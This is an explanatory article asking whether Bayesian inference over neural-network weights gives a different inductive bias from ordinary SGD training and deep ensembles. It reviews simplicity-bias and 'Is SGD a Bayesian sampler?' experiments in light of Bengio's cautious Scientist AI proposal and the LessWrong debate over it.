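# Do Bayesian neural networks have a different inductive prior from ordinary training and ensembles?

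## Networks, priors, posteriors and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights and uses it for every prediction. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible setting, with higher probabilities for settings that explain the data well, and averages their predictions. Researchers have long hoped that this averaging would make networks less prone to confident mistakes, especially on inputs unlike anything in the training data. This matters for AI safety because a confident mistake by a very capable system could be disastrous, but safety researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian approach would prevent one.

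### How a network learns

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the simplest design, in which a network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The full list of weights, w, can run to billions of numbers in a modern network. Every setting of w gives a function from inputs to outputs, but different settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes w but not the network's outputs.

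Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer costs far more than a hesitant one. Training begins from a random initialisation, in which every weight gets a small random value. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then repeats one step many times:

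w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and η is a small step size, so each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The method is "stochastic" because it estimates ∇L(w) at each step from a small random batch of the data. Two runs with different starting weights and batches will normally end at different weights.

Developers often add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights toward zero. This is called weight decay. It is a form of regularisation, which is any measure that pushes training toward some solutions rather than others.

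A low training loss does not determine how a network will behave on other inputs. As Arbel and colleagues point out, infinitely many general rules agree with any finite set of observations. A network that has learned to separate photographs of cats and dogs may be relying on the animals or on the backgrounds, and if the two always went together in training, the loss does not show which. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule over another when both fit the data. The architecture contributes to this bias, and the initialisation, SGD and regularisation may too.

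### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian treatment starts with a weight prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights that the developer chooses before seeing any data. This is often a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. An architecture turns the weight prior into a function prior, a distribution over input-output functions. The *network prior* is the function prior given by a standard architecture with its usual random initialisation or a Gaussian weight prior.

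Once there are data D, each setting of the weights has a likelihood p(D | w), the probability that it gave to the outcomes in the data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator p(D) does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the output y for a new input x, the Bayesian consults every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

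p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This integral is the Bayesian model average. As a simplified example, suppose only three settings fit the data, with posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. For some unfamiliar action, the first two give a 99% probability of "safe" and the third gives 1%. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 89%, whereas the most probable setting alone gives 99%. Averaging makes a difference only because the settings disagree. A main argument for the method in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* is that neural networks have many good solutions that make meaningfully different predictions on test data.

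The single setting with the highest posterior density is the MAP solution (for "maximum a posteriori"). It has a close tie to ordinary training. With a Gaussian weight prior of variance σ², taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + ‖w‖² / 2σ² + constant

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term on the right is the usual classifier's loss, added up over the data, and the second is weight decay. Training with weight decay therefore seeks the MAP solution, and a narrower prior corresponds to a stronger penalty. So the MAP solution and the Bayesian model average can share exactly the same prior. They differ in what they do with the posterior: the first takes the highest point, while the second also counts how much room there is around each solution, so that a broad low hill can outweigh a tall thin spike.

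Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, and most of the work in the field goes into approximating it.

- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** moves through the space of weights like a ball rolling over a landscape with random pushes, and the places it visits are exact samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough.
- **Variational inference** picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member that lies closest to the posterior.
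- **The Laplace approximation** finds the MAP solution and fits a Gaussian around it, wide where the posterior is flat and narrow where it falls away steeply.

Of these methods, HMC approximates the posterior most accurately but needs by far the most compute. The other two, in their usual Gaussian form, describe the posterior around one solution and can miss the rest.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

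There is a much simpler way to get several opinions. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, describe ensembling as training multiple models, for example from different initialisations, and aggregating their predictions. A deep ensemble is the version in which the networks share one architecture, start from different random initialisations and have equal weight in the average. With N networks, its prediction is

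p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_N)]

The formula has the same form as the standard estimate of an integral from random samples. If w₁ to w_N were independent draws from the posterior, the ensemble would estimate the Bayesian model average, but only roughly when N is small. N is often about five. In the example with three settings, there is about a 59% chance that five draws would all miss the setting with 10% posterior probability, whose prediction differs from the other two.

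A classifier's stated probabilities can be trusted if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Its uncertainty can come from two sources. One is noise in the data, such as a blurred photograph, which more training data won't remove. The other is ignorance about which setting of the weights is correct, and a posterior over weights represents this second kind.

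A network can be well calibrated on inputs similar to its training data but poorly calibrated on other inputs. Inputs are *out of distribution* when they come from a different distribution than the training data. One important case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs may be used on photographs taken at night, where the correct label for a dog is still "dog". An input may also have no correct label among the classifier's options, such as a picture of a bus given to a network trained only to tell cats from dogs.

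Ordinary networks can be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. Arbel and colleagues cite a result of Hein and others that, in networks built from a common nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, scaling up a training input far enough makes the network arbitrarily confident in its answer. Arbel and colleagues expect Bayesian networks to become more uncertain as inputs move away from the training data. This expectation is natural, since settings that give similar predictions where the data constrain them can give different predictions elsewhere. Whether it holds depends on how much the predictions of the settings favoured by the posterior actually differ there.

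### Bengio's proposal and the reply

In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed building a safe AI on this kind of reasoning. Bengio worried that ordinary training can settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit equally well, because nothing in the training objective prevents this. More data of the same kind may not help. For example, if two quantities always rise and fall together, either could cause the other, and more passive observation may not reveal which.

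The proposed system would keep a posterior over hypotheses about the world, expressed as something like computer programs. Its prior would favour short ones, giving a hypothesis of description length L a weight proportional to 2^−L, so that an explanation ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Before taking an action a in a context c, the system would search for a hypothesis H for which

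P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

and would reject the action if it found one. Bengio's reasoning is that the correct hypothesis, or at least the best that humans could conceive, must be among those that remain plausible after the data. If the correct hypothesis predicts harm, then some plausible hypothesis predicts harm, and a complete search will find it.

A complete search is infeasible, so Bengio would train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities, in the hope that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posterior even with the same data. The estimates could include bad hypotheses, which would make the system too cautious, or leave out good ones. Bengio regards the omission of a plausible hypothesis, a "missing mode", as the serious danger, because the system could then be confidently wrong about harm. A follow-up paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent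 Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, August 2024), proved bounds on the probability of harm for cautious rules of this sort, assuming that an oracle supplies the posterior. When sharing the paper, one of the co-authors agreed that getting such an oracle is the hard part. Bengio has kept the Bayesian posterior as the training target in later work, including the 2026 version of the proposal.

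Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, were not persuaded. In the comments under *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a repost of the essay, one reader argued that nearly all the interesting work is in determining whether a given hypothesis implies harm. That is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. The reader also doubted that the Bayesian method would improve much on an ordinary ensemble, and asked why people were not already using it widely if it did. Another commenter answered that the method is intractable, and that a usable posterior would let developers choose how probable a harmful hypothesis must be before the system takes it into account. The sceptic replied that developers can already set such a threshold for an ordinary classifier or an ensemble of classifiers.

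The argument resumed in a LessWrong thread on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a paper on AI systems with safety guarantees, co-authored by Bengio. A commenter wrote that the Bayesian aspect of Bengio's agenda "doesn't add much value." Joar Skalse replied that ordinary machine learning keeps a single hypothesis at a time, whereas Bayesian methods might make a model less likely to generalise wrongly, or at least show when it is doing so. The commenter answered that everything depends on the prior, and that under the network prior, the posterior would contain many networks that rely on the same spurious correlation as an ordinary trained network.

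Skalse accepted much of this, agreeing that a Bayesian learner with the network prior should, in the limit, behave very much like a large ensemble. But Skalse thought a Bayesian method could still have practical advantages. It might approximate the posterior with far fewer resources than an enormous ensemble, be easier to prove theorems about, make it easier to reason about very improbable events, and have a prior that people can read or reprogram. The sceptic found the first three unimportant. The sceptic thought the fourth was valuable, but for reasons unrelated to Bayes, since an ensemble of interpretable models would provide most of the same benefit.

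Put together, the sceptical comments amount to an argument with four premises.

1. **A trained network is roughly one draw from the posterior under the network prior.** Random initialisation plays the part of drawing from the prior, and training the part of updating toward networks that fit the data.
2. **An ensemble of N networks is roughly N draws from that posterior.** Averaging their predictions therefore approximates the Bayesian model average.
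3. **Hypotheses too rare to appear among N draws cannot usefully guide action.** An ensemble cannot rule out probabilities of harm much below 1/N, but at that level, the sceptic expects, some hypothesis such as "there is harm whenever humans would be confused" will always raise an alarm, and a system that heeded it would never act.
4. **Developers could impose a better prior on ordinary training by regularisation.** If some other prior would lead to safer generalisations, they could penalise the networks that it disfavours and train in the usual way.

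If this argument is right, Bayesian inference does not itself improve generalisation out of distribution. It would do little to prevent a catastrophic generalisation failure, in which a model that did well in training makes a confident error out of distribution, with severe consequences. A different prior might help a great deal, but getting that benefit would not require a posterior over networks. This matters for Bengio's proposal, because a prior over short programs is not the network prior.

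## What a network's prior over functions is

The sceptical argument depends on the network prior, but people use "prior" for three things: the weight prior p(w), the function prior that an architecture induces from it, and sometimes the inductive bias of a training algorithm. That bias need not match any distribution a Bayesian would write down.

The weight prior affects predictions only through the functions that the weights compute. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov make the stronger claim that the weight prior in isolation "has no meaning".

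### From weights to functions

Mathematically, the function prior is

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights w computes f] p(w) dw

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, if someone draws weights at random many times, P(f) is the share of draws that compute f.

A perceptron, the simplest network, can be worked out by hand if it has only three binary inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian centred on zero, all three are negative with probability 1/8, and the perceptron then outputs 0 for every input. Three binary inputs have eight possible combinations, which allow 2⁸ = 256 conceivable functions, so the function that always outputs 0 would have a probability of only 1/256 if all functions were equally likely.

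Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved a general version. Suppose a perceptron has n Boolean inputs and random weights whose distribution is symmetric around zero. Then the number of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. There are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and each gives a different number, so each number has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Only one function never outputs 1, so it gets all of that probability, while the many functions that output 1 for half of the combinations must divide the same probability among them. This bias towards low-entropy functions arises partly because a perceptron cannot represent every function, but Mingard and colleagues also proved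 that the bias grows stronger as very wide networks gain more layers.

Widening the Gaussian over a perceptron's weights does not change its prior over functions, because multiplying all the weights by 100 leaves the sign of the sum, and so the function, unchanged. A very vague prior over weights can therefore still strongly favour some functions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* contrasts this with a vague prior placed directly on functions, which would amount to white noise and be disastrous for learning. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns against calling a standard Gaussian "uninformative" even as a prior over weights. In a high-dimensional space, it puts nearly all its probability in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the origin, which rarely reflects the developer's beliefs.

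Wilson and Izmailov looked for this structure in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network (a design for images that applies the same weights at every position). They drew its weights at random and gave the untrained network images of handwritten digits. When the weights came from a broad Gaussian, the correlation between the outputs for two images was 0.84 to 0.89 on average if the images showed the same digit, and 0.71 to 0.81 if they showed different digits. So even before training, the network tends to produce more similar outputs for images of the same digit, although the difference is modest.

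### Support and inductive bias

A network that can fit anything may still favour some functions heavily. Wilson and Izmailov distinguish a model's *support*, the range of datasets to which it gives a probability above zero, from its *inductive bias*, how it spreads probability over those datasets. A straight-line model has narrow support because it cannot represent a curve. A large network has very wide support, which includes datasets of pure noise.

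Their demonstration uses a Gaussian process, a distribution directly over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A network's prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. When they trained the Gaussian process on images with random labels, it fitted all of the training labels but classified only 10.4% of test images correctly, about what guessing would give with ten classes. With the true labels, its test accuracy was 54.3%. It could represent both labellings, but the probability it gave to the training labels before training fell as they randomised more of them. Networks' ability to memorise random labels is therefore not evidence that they lack an inductive bias.

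Wilson and Izmailov use "inductive bias" for a property of the function prior alone. Comparing Bayesian inference with ordinary training requires the broader meaning, because a training algorithm could also make some functions more likely than others.

### When the data leave a tie

Suppose that two functions, f and g, give the training data the same likelihood. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

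P(f | D) / P(g | D) = [P(D | f) P(f)] / [P(D | g) P(g)] = P(f) / P(g)

The likelihoods and P(D) cancel, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data can change the odds only if f and g assign different probabilities to some of it.

As an example with made-up numbers, take three binary inputs, a, b and c. There are eight possible rows, and the training data give the correct output for six of them. In all six, the output equals a. The two missing rows are the ones in which b and c are both 1. Four functions still fit:

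| Function | Output for 0,1,1 | Output for 1,1,1 | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a | 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.67 |
| Copy a, but output 1 if b and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Copy a, but output 0 if b and c are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Copy a, but reverse it if b and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

The four priors add up to 0.030. The other 252 functions contradict at least one of the labels, so their posterior probability is zero, and each posterior in the table is the prior divided by 0.030. "Copy a" started out five times as probable as the second function and still is. Seeing the same six rows another million times would not change this ratio. A label of 0 for 0,1,1 would eliminate the second and fourth functions, but the odds between the other two would remain five to one.

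The Bayesian model average gives an 80% probability to the output of "copy a" on each missing row. All of that confidence comes from the prior. If the prior made all 256 functions equally probable, the average would be 50% on both rows, because the six labels would give no information about the other two. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested a learner with this uniform prior. It had seven binary inputs and labels for 64 of the 128 rows, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. It picked one uniformly at random and did no better than chance on the remaining rows.

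This result applies only to functions that fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have carried information about the diagnosis that was missing from the rest of the image. If so, the training data favour the wrong function, and a prior would have to outweigh the data.

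### What counts as a meaningful difference

For this comparison, two learning methods differ in substance if they give different weights to functions that agree on the training data. A function's weight is its posterior probability in Bayesian inference, and in ordinary training it is the share of runs, over all random initialisations and batches, that end at that function. The sceptic's first premise is that these shares match the posterior under the network prior.

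A second learner could assign the four functions the table's priors in reverse order (0.002, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.020). Both learners would get all six training rows right, and so would get a perfect score on any test made up of those rows. But on each of the two missing rows, the first learner gives 80% probability to the output of "copy a" and the second gives it 20%, so the definition correctly distinguishes them even though their test accuracy is the same. Two methods with quite different weight priors do not differ in substance if they weigh the functions identically.

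The definition also distinguishes how a method weighs functions from whether it averages over them. A method that draws one function from the posterior weighs the functions in the same way as a method that averages over all of them. On the row 0,1,1, the first method outputs 1 in 20% of its runs, while the second gives 1 a probability of 20% in every run. The averaged probability is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but averaging does not favour a different generalisation.

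Ties of this kind occur in real systems. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that did not affect accuracy on ordinary test data. In every application they studied, including medical imaging and language processing, the models performed differently from one another on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Functions with near-equal test accuracy can therefore disagree in practice, and if they did not, it would hardly matter how a method weighs them. Because these were repeated runs of one method, they do not show that two methods weigh functions differently.

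### Simplicity bias in random networks

The made-up prior in the table favours the simplest rule, and real networks do something similar. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions on its 128 possible inputs, and the network can compute nearly all of them. They sampled its weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

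A few functions appeared again and again, and all of these were simple. The measure of simplicity was how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of 128 outputs. The pattern followed an upper bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of these directly, and the rest is an extrapolation from the curve. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect. As one would expect, networks trained on a complex, random-looking target generalised poorly.

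Simple functions are common because many settings of the weights compute them. For example, any three negative numbers make the perceptron always output 0. A complex function needs precisely adjusted weights, which a random draw is very unlikely to produce. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found that these two effects nearly cancel in a typical network, so a random draw is about as likely to give a function of one complexity as another.

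They then weakened the bias toward simple functions by widening the Gaussian over the weights, which makes complex functions more probable in a ten-layer network with the tanh activation (the fixed nonlinear function in each layer). They trained networks with a narrow and a wide Gaussian until both made no errors on the same 64 rows. The main difference between the two kinds of network was the function prior, and on simple targets the networks with the wide Gaussian made far more errors on the other 64 rows. Even with the wide Gaussian, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, so a network can have a huge simplicity bias that is still too weak to generalize well.

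Most of these experiments used small networks with yes-or-no outputs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of designs. They drew random weights and measured how quickly each network's output varied across a grid of inputs. With the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, nearly all the networks computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, deeper networks and larger weights gave much more complex functions. The number of units per layer made no difference.

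Two other common components, residual connections and layer normalisation, also biased networks towards simplicity. To test whether this bias was inevitable, Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias towards either slow or fast variation. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. SGD could train it, but it was useless in practice. They also generated 1,000 sequences of text from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, drawing new random weights for each one. These sequences were more compressible than random ones, and how compressible they were depended on the activation function.

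Each architecture therefore has its own prior. Nobody can count functions this way for a larger network, but *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for estimating how likely a network with random weights is to behave almost exactly like a given trained network, and applies it to Pythia 31M, a small language model.

### When simplicity misleads

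A bias toward simple functions helps only if the right function is simpler than the wrong ones that also fit the training data. For example, an image classifier may identify waterbirds by the water in the background because the water is easier to recognise than the birds.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest two-part description of the labels, which counts the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. If describing a rule f takes −log₂ P(f) bits, where P is the prior, the rule with the shortest total description is the one with the highest posterior probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule based on the background is 100 bits shorter than a rule based on the bird, but is wrong for 1% of the training images. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per image, so the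 bird rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 1,240 images. But if the background matches the label in every training image, the background rule stays 100 bits shorter however many images there are, and exact Bayesian inference under this prior would favour the wrong rule by 2¹⁰⁰ to one.

The most direct experiments on this question change a network's bias and test which rule it learns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, such as a vehicle or an animal. Either half was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on images in which only one half was informative. The ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function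 optimised for the photographs relied on them much more, although the architecture and training data were otherwise the same. With enough further training, however, these networks came to rely mainly on the simpler digits again.

In the same paper, activation functions that favoured more complex functions also improved results on many tabular datasets, on predicting quantities, and on modular arithmetic, where one network learned the rule about ten times faster. They barely helped on ordinary image classification. Teney and colleagues suggest this is because researchers arrived at today's standard designs by trial and error, largely on images.

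These were small networks, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that most existing measures of simplicity bias had not been validated on large models. Simplicity also does not fully describe the function prior, because knowing that an architecture favours simple functions does not tell us which of several equally simple functions it will favour. Teney and colleagues found that, on a dataset of house numbers, networks with different activation functions could be equally complex by their measure and still differ in accuracy.

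## Whether ordinary training samples from the posterior

The sceptic's first premise is that a trained network is roughly one draw from the posterior. If so, repeated training runs should produce each function with a frequency close to its posterior probability. There are too many functions to check them all, but researchers can count how often each pattern of answers appears on a small set of test inputs.

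### Two probabilities for the same function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). (One co-author, Joar Skalse, later took part in the LessWrong dispute.) In their main experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images from the MNIST dataset. They counted two networks as the same function if both fitted all the training images and gave the same labels to the test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

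For each function, they estimated two probabilities:

- **The probability that SGD reaches it.** They trained the network a million times from random initialisations, stopped each run after the first pass through the data in which it got every training image right, and counted how often each pattern of test labels appeared.
- **The probability that a random draw of weights computes it, given that the draw fits the training data.** This is the posterior probability if the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit every label and 0 for all others. Drawing weights until they happened to fit 10,000 labels would be hopeless, so they replaced the network with its infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process. If the two labels are treated as the numbers −1 and 1, with squared error as the loss, the posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. They drew a million samples from it and converted the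 outputs back into labels.

The average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The functions found in these samples were many orders of magnitude more probable, and their probabilities under SGD and under the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions, the same ones for both methods, made up 90% of the probability. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

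Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM (a network for sequences) on film reviews, and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. They also tried several variants of SGD. The agreement was weaker when they trained with the usual loss for classifiers, possibly because estimating the posterior then required a further approximation.

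The remaining differences, which they called "second order", are not always small. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Then quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so it cannot match all of these runs equally well.

The gap was much larger when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at one of them, so training was clearly not sampling from the posterior in this case. The posterior also generalised better, with an average error of 5.80%, compared with 13.4% for the trained networks.

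Mingard and colleagues offer an informal explanation for both results. A function's posterior probability depends on the volume of weight settings that compute it, while the chance that SGD reaches it depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that function. Although these quantities differ, if one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, it will probably have a much larger basin of attraction too. Noisy labels make the posterior much less concentrated on a few functions, so the details of the optimiser can matter more than the differences in volume.

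### What the agreement leaves open

The comparison assumes that an infinitely wide network is a good substitute for the real one. In the infinite limit, the architecture fixes how similar any two inputs are before training starts, whereas a finite network can learn which features matter. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to reduce this problem and cited earlier evidence that the approximation works well for finite networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. The approximation can also be better for some inputs than others. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) develops a theory of posteriors that accounts for feature learning and compares its predictions with those of the infinite-width approximation at an input chosen because the two differ more there.

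A more serious limitation for safety is the choice of test inputs. All 100 came from the same source as the training data, and the experiment treats networks that label them identically as the same, even if they behave differently on other inputs. Suppose one pattern of labels has a 20% probability under both methods. The networks that produce it follow either rule A or rule B, which disagree only on unusual inputs. If SGD reached rule A in 18% of runs and rule B in 2%, while the posterior gave 2% to rule A and 18% to rule B, the experiment would still show perfect agreement.

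Using many more test images would be impractical. Mingard and colleagues point out that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed, because each pattern of labels becomes much rarer.

### The case that the optimiser adds a useful bias

Many researchers have argued that networks generalise well because of how SGD searches, not only because of which functions the architecture makes common. The clearest support comes from simple models. As Peleg and Hein recount, Soudry and others proved in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

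This differs from drawing a classifier at random from the posterior. Suppose there are only two training examples, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, with different labels. Any threshold between them fits. If the prior makes all thresholds equally probable, a posterior draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, but gradient descent always ends at 0.5, the centre of the posterior. For a new input at 0.6, gradient descent always gives the same label as the example at 1, while posterior draws give that label only 60% of the time. The Bayesian model average also favours that label, with a probability of 60%.

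One way to test whether anything similar happens in deep networks is to remove gradient descent and see what is lost.

### Training by guessing

The rival *volume hypothesis* is that weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more of weight space than those that fit it but generalise badly, so almost any method of finding a fit will find a good one. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained an image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that do not use gradients in the usual way, and all the resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model.

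Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used a method they called "guess and check". They drew every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly. This draws directly from the posterior that gives equal likelihood to every perfect fit, with no infinite-width approximation. They used a LeNet network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Such a network can fit all of its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so bad solutions exist. Yet the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to networks trained with SGD.

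Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with a similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. In their presentation of the work, they note that SGD would otherwise perform much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss even though they classify every training image correctly. This restriction makes the result weaker evidence for the sceptic's premise, which concerns how often training reaches each function overall.

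Guessing also quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. Someone who labelled images by flipping a coin would get all 32 labels right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that start from one setting of the weights, make small changes, such as to one weight at a time, and keep those that improve it. The networks found this way also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But these searches follow a path through weight space, as SGD does, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

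### Separating the architecture from the optimiser

Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing experiment and traced much of the apparent agreement between SGD and guessing to a poor initialisation. Chiang and colleagues had drawn SGD's initial weights from the same distribution they used for guessing, between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce very large outputs, so the loss falls almost to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then has almost no gradient to follow and stops close to the first fit it reaches.

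Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Their average test accuracies were:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Changing the scale of the weights did not affect guessing because, as with a perceptron, it does not change the labels. With the standard initialisation, SGD had less than a quarter of the error rate of guessing. When Peleg and Hein used SGD to further train networks found by guessing, nearly all of them improved, even though they already fitted every training image.

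They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to guessed networks, so they attribute this benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and either harmed networks trained with SGD or made no difference to them. They attribute this effect to the architecture. Wider networks trained with SGD also had larger margins, as one would expect from the theory for linear classifiers.

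These results are strong evidence against premise 1 for very small training sets, but weaker evidence against Bayesian inference itself. Peleg and Hein measured the average accuracy of individual guessed networks, and averaging the predictions of many such networks might have been more accurate. Guessing also gives equal weight to every network that fits the training data, whereas the usual classifier's likelihood would favour networks that are more confident in the correct labels. In a two-class problem, a correctly classified image has a likelihood between 1/2 and 1, so with 16 images this could make one network up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as probable as another. A posterior that used this likelihood might therefore be closer to SGD.

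The two main experiments also used different numbers of training images, 16 in one and 10,000 in the other. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD matched the posterior more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. They usually stopped training as soon as the network fit the training data perfectly, which gives the optimiser's own bias less time to affect the result. But a variant of SGD still matched the posterior closely after 64 more passes through the data.

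### Recent proofs and measurements

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proved that how well guessing works, meaning drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data, can depend on a network's width and depth. The paper studied matrix factorisation, in which a model recovers a matrix from a limited number of measurements by multiplying several matrices together, much as a network combines its layers. As the model gets wider, guessing generalises worse, eventually doing no better than chance. This was the first proof that gradient descent can do better than guessing. As the model gets deeper, however, guessing improves. Peleg and Hein found the opposite effect of depth in image networks, so neither result is a general rule.

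A proof by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, supports the volume hypothesis. Suppose that a small ReLU network with d layers of w units computes the correct rule, and that someone draws a larger network, with D layers of W units, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that this network is wrong on a new input from the training distribution is at most of the order

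wdWD / n

Traditional bounds grow at least as fast as the number of weights, which is about W²D. If W = 1,000, w = 10 and d = 2, the new bound is about 50 times smaller. It is smaller because the large network can compute the same function as the small one when its extra units are switched off. Once a unit always outputs zero, the weights on its output can take any value, so a single small network corresponds to a very large volume of the large network's weight space.

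The bound still grows with the width W, so it does not conflict with the result for matrix factorisation. Madhow and Wang also say that nobody could train a network this way. Their proof shows that a posterior draw can generalise well without an optimiser, but not that SGD makes such a draw.

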